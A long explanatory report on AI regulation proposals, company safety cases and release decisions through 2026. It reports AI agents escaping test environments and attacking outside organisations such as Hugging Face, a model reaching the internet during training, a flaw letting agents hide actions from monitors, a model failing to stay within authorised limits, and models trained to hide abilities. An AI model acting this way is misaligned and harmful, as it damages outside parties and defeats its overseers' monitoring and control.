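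### Amodei's three essays

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he had considered strict legislation premature. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic thought that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws such as SB 53, which would give legislators evidence for more precise rules later.

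Amodei believed that the evidence had now arrived. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposals that accompanied his essay, its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. But he also worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology. His choice to wait illustrates the evidence dilemma, since waiting made it clearer what to regulate but left less time to do it.

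Anthropic's CEO now wanted to model AI regulation on the FAA. Outside testers would examine frontier models for four risks: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) notes that this went further than President Trump's executive order on AI because the testing would be mandatory.

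Anthropic's draft legislation would apply only to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in spending on AI research. It sets the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, much as SB 53 does.

Amodei is less clear about who carries the burden of proof. In his comparison with the FAA, he writes that the government should block models "if they do not meet high standards of safety". Under that rule, a developer with inconclusive evidence has to wait, as an aircraft maker does. But under his list of proposals, the government may block a model only after finding that it presents unacceptable risks, so a company could release a model whose assessment was inconclusive. Anthropic's summary follows the second rule, giving the government power over models that "pose a significant risk of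 catastrophic harm".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei moved from testing to speed. He called on the industry to slow the growth of capabilities until safety research could catch up, according to Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026), in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. The second part followed on 30 November and proposed five principles for legislation, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists:

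- Developers must assess risks before a public release, and also when they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties must test and audit the models. Officials may block release, training or internal use if the risk to society is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators must have nearly the same access to a company as its employees.
- A company must wait about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible agency may extend the wait.
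- Officials may block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security fall short of what its capabilities require.

In June Amodei wanted officials to control deployment, but by November he wanted them to control development as well. He had become more worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones, because it could happen inside a company before anyone sought permission to release anything.

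Amodei does not ask for certainty. Mowshowitz quotes him as writing that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" but can make them very small. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation. He therefore relies on judging a company's conduct after harm occurs as well as judging beforehand whether the risk is acceptable.

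The waiting period doesn't require the developer to show anything. When it ends, the company may proceed unless the agency extends it, so the company benefits if the evidence is inconclusive. As in the option-value example, the delay is worthwhile only if people are likely enough to learn something from it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI considers the proposed periods too short. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that nothing Amodei proposes would stop AI progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today".

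Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case. According to Common Dreams, they argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies would keep taking risks "with a stamp of approval". Their argument is a version of premise 3, but they use it to call for stricter rules. If they are right, the approval of powerful models would depend on how cautious the official was, because there would be no good evidence for either decision.

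Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI agrees with much of the November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. He says the only federal bill the company has supported is an industry draft from October. That draft would override some state laws and prevent the government from blocking a model unless it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. The government would bear a very heavy burden of proof, since few tests could show that a catastrophe was imminent. In his essay, by contrast, Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and says passing his five principles will be one of his top priorities. The principles are still only an outline, so Congress would have to decide what counts as an unacceptable risk.

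### A ban with no exit

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill on 23 September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and a new federal department would supervise the destruction of any that existed. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

The summary gives no condition for lifting the ban, and the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes it as permanent. A later Congress could repeal it, but evidence of safety would not by itself end the ban.

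The bill's separate pause on other advanced AI would end once the new department is running and has set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). For most frontier models, the sponsors propose a licensing system and leave the department to decide how safe a model must be.

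Neither the critics' argument about impossible conditions nor Ball's complaint about conditional bans applies to the permanent ban, because Sanders and Casar don't set a condition. But a permanent ban fits Gardiner's conditions poorly. If scientists found a safe way to build superintelligence in 2050, the law would still forbid it, and people would lose far more than a few years' progress.

Sanders has also proposed a moratorium on new data centres. According to PolicyRisk, it would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains with workers and protect consumers from higher utility bills. Even a perfect safety case would not end the moratorium, because most of these conditions do not concern whether an AI system is dangerous.

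The Los Angeles Times reported that the superintelligence bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 2027, when a new Congress begins with a Democratic majority in the House. Casar said on a podcast in November that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract some Republicans, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

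### Testing and approval without a ban

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, called in November for governments to approve AI systems as they approve drugs. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for slowing deployment but not development. Pharmaceutical laboratories may experiment with dangerous compounds, but a drug must pass checks before it reaches pharmacies. A similar rule for AI would let researchers build a system in order to study it. The rule depends on the laboratory being a safe place for the experiment, however, and an AI system, unlike a drug compound, could work on its own successor while still there.

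Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body. Such a body could try to write the test and set the passing score that Ball said he would welcome. It could block a model's release only if a law or a contract made its standards binding.

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed milder plans than the Sanders–Casar bill. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from the Republican Josh Hawley, would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Developers would have to take part before deploying a system, but they wouldn't need to pass. The FRONTIER Act, from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would place outside evaluators inside the laboratories. OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company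 Behavior* (2026). Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, warns that outside testers can't change what companies do unless other measures back them up.

A discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have independent organisations verify developers' work. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Representative Trahan's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the draft's defined terms. The drafters thus assume that some catastrophic risk will remain after a developer's mitigation reaches an acceptable level.

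| Proposal | Standard | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii bill, 2024 | "Affirmative proof of safety", with no stated threshold | A new state office | The office would probably refuse |
| SB 1047, first draft | The developer can reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | The developer, who certifies to the state | Training may continue with safeguards |
| SB 1047, final version | Reasonable care, and no unreasonable risk at release | The developer, and later a court | Release may be lawful |
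| SB 53, 2025 | None beyond the company's own framework | The developer | The company may release the model |
| *Taking control*, 2023 | Extinction risk below a set limit | A regulator | The experiment may not begin |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | No significant risk of catastrophe | The government, using outside assessments | The company may probably release the model |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Acceptable risk, with safeguards that match capabilities | An agency | The agency may extend the waiting period |
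| Sanders–Casar, advanced AI | Rules that a new department would write | The department | The company may not deploy without approval |
| Sanders–Casar, superintelligence | No standard would be enough | Congress, in advance | The ban applies whatever the evidence |

Only the Hawaii bill can fairly be read as demanding certainty, and even that bill is ambiguous. Premise 3 is therefore much weaker against legislation than against the slogans. It still has some force against *Taking control*, which requires evidence that, by its own admission, nobody can yet provide.

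### Objections to a power of approval

Opponents can accept all of this and still not trust anyone with the power to refuse a release. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, calls the regulator the single point of failure in Amodei's plan. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never asks how to align the officials who could shut it down. An administration could delay a model because its maker had criticised the president, and approve a donor's model with little scrutiny.

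Officials would be most able to do this where the evidence is weakest. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on the method used. With results like these, an official who could choose the method could largely determine the verdict.

Le Pogam's complaint is unfair to Amodei's June essay, which limits the blocking power to four risks and calls for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. These limits would stop an official from blocking a model for the political views in its output. They would do less to stop an official who had a political motive but cited a loss-of-control risk, because a judge would struggle to say that the risk estimate was wrong. A law could reduce this danger by setting the tests and passing scores in advance, but then officials couldn't easily respond to a risk the tests missed.

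Le Pogam also says that rules for companies with many lawyers let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. A paper that Bogen co-wrote for CDT in September likewise warns of "regulatory moats". Anthropic's answer is to exempt small companies through its thresholds for revenue and research spending. A start-up could then train a large model without supervision until it became a big business. Newsom complained about this gap when he vetoed SB 1047, since a small company's model might be just as dangerous. Lower thresholds would close the gap but increase the burden on newcomers.

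Trump objects mainly because of rivalry with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", he said at the United Nations in September, according to Roll Call. Amodei agrees that authoritarian states must not reach superintelligence first, so he rejects a full pause. But he thinks the United States can be careful if it protects its lead. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off remote access from China to data centres.

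It is uncertain how much time for caution the American lead over China would allow. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker. An American company that completed two major models a year and waited 90 days after each could lose up to six months, which is the whole lead at the low end of that range. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because the company could continue other research while it waited. Export controls also make an agreement harder to reach. Observer reports that China already suspects that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated attempt to stop it from catching up.

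The objection is stronger against Sanders and Casar, whose ban would bind American companies whatever China did. Their bill would require the government to seek international agreements, but the ban would take effect without them. Roll Call reports that some people in the industry oppose a mandatory pause at home without such an agreement. Sanders replies that companies whose leaders admit they are losing control shouldn't be allowed to continue. Trump's argument works only if the country that first builds a superintelligence can control it, because building one first is no victory if nobody can.

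The most specific problem with the Sanders–Casar bill is its undefined terms. It would ban any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason reports that one of the six listed traits is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their description, the permanent part of the bill would cover models already in use.

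The sponsors also describe superintelligence inconsistently. Their one-page summary covers systems that match or exceed human abilities across "a broad range of domains or tasks", while their press release, published in Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. A model that equalled but did not exceed people at a hundred kinds of office work might therefore be prohibited under the first description but not the second.

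Congress often leaves an agency to define a broad term, as it did with "adequate protection" from nuclear reactors. That works reasonably well when a company can ask the agency for a decision before it acts, but it is much harder to defend when a researcher could go to prison. Reason notes that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so an engineer might commit a crime by ignoring the chance that a model would have a banned trait.

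In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues try to avoid most of these objections. They want measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated AI research proves harmless, and that would not concentrate power in a few companies. They would first specify how much automation of AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed that threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to making further automation safer. Developers would then know in advance what would lead the government to intervene. But someone would still have to measure how much of the research AI was doing, and for now the companies hold most of the records needed.

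## Safety cases, release decisions and incidents at AI companies

Most of the bills and proposals would let a developer go ahead once it has persuaded somebody that the risk is acceptable. Companies in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often do this with a safety case, and some AI companies have begun to borrow the method. The AI companies' attempts, and their record of releasing, testing and withholding models, are the most direct evidence on whether anyone can meet a standard short of certainty.

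### What a safety case has to establish

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out in detail what a developer of advanced AI would have to argue. The top claim is that if the developer deploys its system in a stated setting for a stated period, the chance of a catastrophe is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1 per cent. They define a catastrophe as devastation of a specified severity, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they want much lower thresholds for worse outcomes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses a similar standard without a number, counting a system as "safe enough" if it poses no unacceptable risk.

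Like the AI Futures Project's monthly cap, a threshold of 0.1 per cent is less strict than it sounds, because the risk adds up across companies and periods. If five companies each renewed a safety case four times a year and just met the threshold every time, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 18 per cent, assuming independent risks. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, a regulator would have to set the threshold at about 0.005 per cent.

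To support the top claim, the developer describes everything it wants to deploy, including the safeguards and the staff who review flagged answers. It then breaks "no catastrophe" down into specific outcomes to rule out, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model. Finally, it assesses what each part of the system could do alone and what the parts could do together. Showing that one copy of a model is harmless is not enough, because a company may run millions of copies.

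Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond. An inability argument is that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, like a robber who is an infant. A control argument is that monitoring and other barriers stop a model that might otherwise be dangerous, as jail stops a robber. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause a catastrophe but won't, like a robber who could take the diamond but doesn't steal. A deference argument relies on an AI adviser whose judgement people have good reason to trust, much as the diamond's owner might rely on the head of a security firm who vouches that it is safe.

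They expect developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models become more capable. They also rate sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be and whether they would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. Arguments from trustworthiness will probably need fundamental advances in research, because a model that behaves well in tests may be waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave. The arguments developers can make now are mostly about models that are still fairly weak.

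### One argument in detail

Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot couldn't help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Testing this directly would be dangerous, so a red team (experts who play the part of attackers) lists the ways a terrorist might use the model and designs harmless "proxy tasks" that test for the necessary skills. A simple proxy task is a set of exam questions on the subject. If the model fails the proxy tasks, the company infers that it couldn't help make a real weapon.

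That inference depends on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence the company could offer | How the claim could be false |
|---|---|---|
| A model that fails the proxy tasks could not help make the weapon | Experts' reasons for thinking that every route requires these skills | There is a route that doesn't require them |
| The model fails the tasks even after engineers train it to do them | Scores before and after the extra training | Better prompts would have produced better answers |
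| The extra training brings out any ability the model has | Research on when such training works | The training examples were too few or too narrow, or the model resisted |
| The model will stay incapable throughout the period | Continued testing, and security against theft | The model learns from its users, or someone modifies it |
| The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding uses for the model | An assessment of who the attackers are and what resources they have | Someone builds software around the model that makes it much more capable |

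The claim about the red team is arguably the weakest. Clymer and colleagues accept that red teams will inevitably miss some threats, so the company has to argue that what they miss doesn't matter. The claim about extra training is also doubtful, but researchers can test it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then found that further training on a few good examples was often enough to bring it back. Nobody can run a similar check on the red team, because it would have to be compared with strangers whose ideas are unknown.

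A company can use a wide margin of safety to compensate for tricks that its red team missed. If the model fails even much easier versions of the tasks, such a trick probably won't make it dangerous. This works well for a model like OpenAI's GPT-2, built in 2019, which could barely stay on topic for a page.

Without a wide margin, the company needs high confidence in every claim. If it is 95 per cent sure of each of the five, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 77 per cent. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent if any claim is false. The risk, by the formula Ord and colleagues use, is then about 0.23 per cent, more than twice the 0.1 per cent threshold, even if there is no risk when all the claims are true. Getting below the threshold would take about 98 per cent confidence in each claim, and it is hard to say what evidence would justify 98 per cent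 rather than 95.

Stephen Barrett and colleagues tried to assign such numbers in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), using a similar argument about cyber attacks. They found this difficult, but it helped them improve the argument. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan still described the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent" and set out to rethink its foundations.

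A safety case can also mislead because the people writing it want to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend that independent experts write an opposing "risk case", and that the regulator hear both sides as a court would.

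Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it could no longer argue strongly that its models lacked dangerous capabilities in biology. The models passed most of the tests that the company could run quickly, so it couldn't argue convincingly that the risk was low, though the results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

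Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity" and has responded by adding safeguards as though the risk were real. Since May 2025 it has used automatic filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It has in effect moved from an inability argument to a control argument, as Clymer and colleagues predicted. Anthropic says these protections proved feasible at a reasonable cost. They mainly guard against people with modest resources and expertise, so their success is weak evidence about whether a company could stop a determined government.

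### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, divided models into levels of danger and listed the safeguards required at each. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In October 2024, Anthropic repeated that it would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, in a notice reproduced as *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*.

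Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise. It gives a collective action problem as the reason. The old policy required the company to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. But if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

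A further reason Anthropic gives in its announcement is that it had left the safeguards for the most dangerous levels largely undefined, and now thought some of them "might prove outright impossible" without collective action. As an example, it cites a RAND report that describes security against model theft by the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy.

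This amounts to saying that one company could not both meet the strictest requirements and keep building more dangerous models. Anthropic could still have kept its promise by stopping, but it ruled out stopping alone. Its decision supports the critics' warning that an unmet condition becomes a ban, and shows how a company may react when it expects the ban to apply only to itself.

Anthropic's policy is poor evidence that no standard could work, because it recommends one for the whole industry. Under that standard, which is close to reasonable assurance, every frontier developer would make "a strong argument" that its systems won't cause specified catastrophes, and outside bodies would decide which arguments are adequate. Anthropic commits to following its recommendations only where it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same.

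Anthropic now publishes safety goals for itself, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a report on its risks every three to six months. The reports explain why it believes that the benefits of training or releasing its models justify the risks. The old test was an absolute limit, so a very useful but dangerous model that would have failed it may pass now that the company weighs risks against benefits. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

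Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and argued for the change, had defended early and imperfect commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In such a commitment, a company says that if a model can do a particular dangerous thing, certain protections must be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't. People who disagree about when the danger will arrive can still agree on this, because the commitment places little burden on the company until the ability appears. Karnofsky thought companies should start with rough versions and improve them, since a finished science of AI risk might come too late.

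Anthropic's experience gives this argument some support. The company says the policy pushed it to build its filters, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. These are Anthropic's judgements about its own policy, but California later required large developers to publish such frameworks.

Companies can weaken their commitments as well as strengthen them. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published with the new version of the policy, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. He admits that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned even a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Competition was the most obvious reason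 to break such a promise, so making an exception for it gives outsiders little assurance.

OpenAI has a similar exception. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars it from releasing a model with a "High" level of dangerous ability until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the higher "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards during development. But *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says OpenAI might adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. Both companies therefore accept a standard short of certainty, but neither promises to keep to it regardless of what its competitors do.

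### The record of releasing first

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released progressively larger versions and then, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, published the full model in November. Two computer scientists had already built and released their own copy in August. Critics of caution often cite the GPT-2 release as a false alarm.

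Withholding GPT-2 was a false positive, but the delay caused few problems. People waited nine months for a model with few practical uses, and researchers used the time to study how convincing its writing was and how to detect it. But the lack of harm from the model is little evidence about more capable ones, because GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage.

A better example of release and correction is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made the chatbot flatter its users and agree with almost anything. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the standard test results looked good and the company released the update. Users complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within days, which was possible because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers.

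Society can survive and learn from most of the harm AI has caused so far. But several families have sued AI companies, claiming that chatbots contributed to a relative's suicide, a loss no later update can repair. The record supports releasing systems and learning from their use when harms are visible and each one is limited. It includes no test of this approach on a system that could do irreversible harm to the whole world.

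### Attacks by models under test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

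At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations dating back to April. Google and Meta have also reported that models escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next. In all the OpenAI cases the article describes, nobody had told the models to do this.

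These incidents happened while companies were testing models, so a rule that covered only public release would not have applied to them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards the company was already using for customers would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, OpenAI had the necessary protection but was not applying it inside the laboratory. Amodei's November principles would at least apply there, since they extend to training and internal use.

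The investigation also reports that months earlier, two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring during tests of new models. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes security reports seriously and recognises a need to move faster. Under a standard of reasonable care, such a warning could matter a great deal in court because it suggests that the company knew about the problem, but a court would consider it only after someone had been harmed.

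The test also poses a problem for defenders of strict standards, because OpenAI was running it to measure a dangerous ability, which is the kind of evidence a safety case requires. A law that demanded more evidence before release could lead companies to run more such tests, and each test carries some risk. Clymer and colleagues recommend harmless proxy tasks for this reason, but these reveal less than testing the ability directly. Testing is therefore a poor substitute for caution unless the laboratory can contain the system it is testing.

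The incidents also partly support the opposite side. The reported damage was limited, and OpenAI learned enough from it to rebuild its defences. The models of learning from use depend on warnings like these. But OpenAI was slow to absorb the lesson. On 20 September another of its models gained limited access to the internet during training because of an error in the system meant to keep it offline.

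In October, outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its safeguards for customers, but the reviewers had not verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If a company takes months to discover what its models have done, it may be too late to correct some of the mistakes.

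### Pauses and withheld models

The companies have also held models back. In April 2026 Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix software flaws in their own systems before others exploited them. This middle course between release and a ban let defenders use the model immediately while delaying access for the people most likely to misuse it.

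OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cyber attacks. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some of its training for two weeks. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that the company's largest run would stay on hold. That run restarted on 28 August under new security rules. A few days later, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. It began to release the model in September, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited to a small group.

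That judgement rested on a standard short of certainty. OpenAI reports that, in a test, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden help with cyber attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. More than one attempt in twelve still got past the model's own refusals, so the company also relied on other barriers, including filters and monitoring. Outsiders can see that Astra is better protected than its predecessor, but OpenAI published no probability of severe harm, so they cannot tell whether the remaining risk is one in 100 or one in 100,000.

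OpenAI also built a trap modelled on the Hugging Face attack, giving each model a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That result is less reassuring if OpenAI ran few tests or Astra recognised the trap. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company now requires new models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use them, which is earlier than public release.

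After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. During the pause, teams of its agents tried to break out of the new defences and found flaws that the company then repaired. Training resumed on 1 October without access to the live internet. The option-value model favours waiting when, as here, a company uses the pause to look for specific faults and finds some.

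During the same pause, OpenAI proposed moving the safety check to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls these an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It therefore wants to require the best safety argument developers can make, without claiming that they can yet write a rigorous one.

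OpenAI's guidelines would let several senior managers review a safety case and give each of them a veto, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Managers' performance reviews would also hold them accountable for incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. All these managers work for the company that wants to train the model, so nobody is obliged to make the opposing case that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

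Outside assessors could do that, but in October OpenAI was still finalising contracts with them, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The article also reports that the three researchers warned that their dismissal could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Whichever account is right, the reliability of an internal safety case depends on employees being willing to point out its faults.

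OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Its predecessor had done well on this, so good results for one version did not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) cites the model as an example of the company holding back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The company says it has now introduced safety cases and requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and admits that this slows its releases.

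InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, a decision the company says was unrelated to any incident. The field did not stop in any of these cases. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale while OpenAI withheld its successor, and other companies kept releasing models. A condition can therefore block one model without banning AI, even when the company can't say how long meeting it will take. But these delays lasted weeks or months and concerned problems that engineers could identify, so they don't show that anyone could meet a similar condition for superintelligence.

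OpenAI now proposes a similar condition. On 30 November Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the limits could rise as safety methods improve. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). They also want common standards because OpenAI's own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its promise.

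The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, along with other tests to decide when a model has reached the limit. InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, accepts that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without its score showing that it had reached the limit. The proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

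## What surveys say about consensus and consent

The signers of the 2025 statement would lift their proposed prohibition on superintelligence only after broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in. They defined neither condition, but surveys give some idea of how far off both are. Most surveys of researchers measure how likely they think a disaster is, which isn't quite the same as whether they agree on safety.

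### How AI researchers rate the danger

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its latest survey took place in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10 per cent. It kept 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

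*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the 2023 survey's main question on catastrophe, which asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, when the mean was 18.3 per cent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

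The question in the 2023 survey covers both human extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, so the answers don't give a probability of extinction alone. Journalists often leave out the second outcome. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines after the survey announced that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity.

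The respondents may also be unrepresentative. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample. People who worry about extinction may also be keener to fill in a survey about it. AI Impacts is not neutral either, as its blog promises to explain why AI is a "doom-risk". AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method on the grounds that four differently worded questions in 2023 all produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. That is a good answer to complaints about wording, but it doesn't address the 90 per cent who never replied. Self-selection can make a large difference. People who came to a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5 per cent on nearly the same question before the event started.

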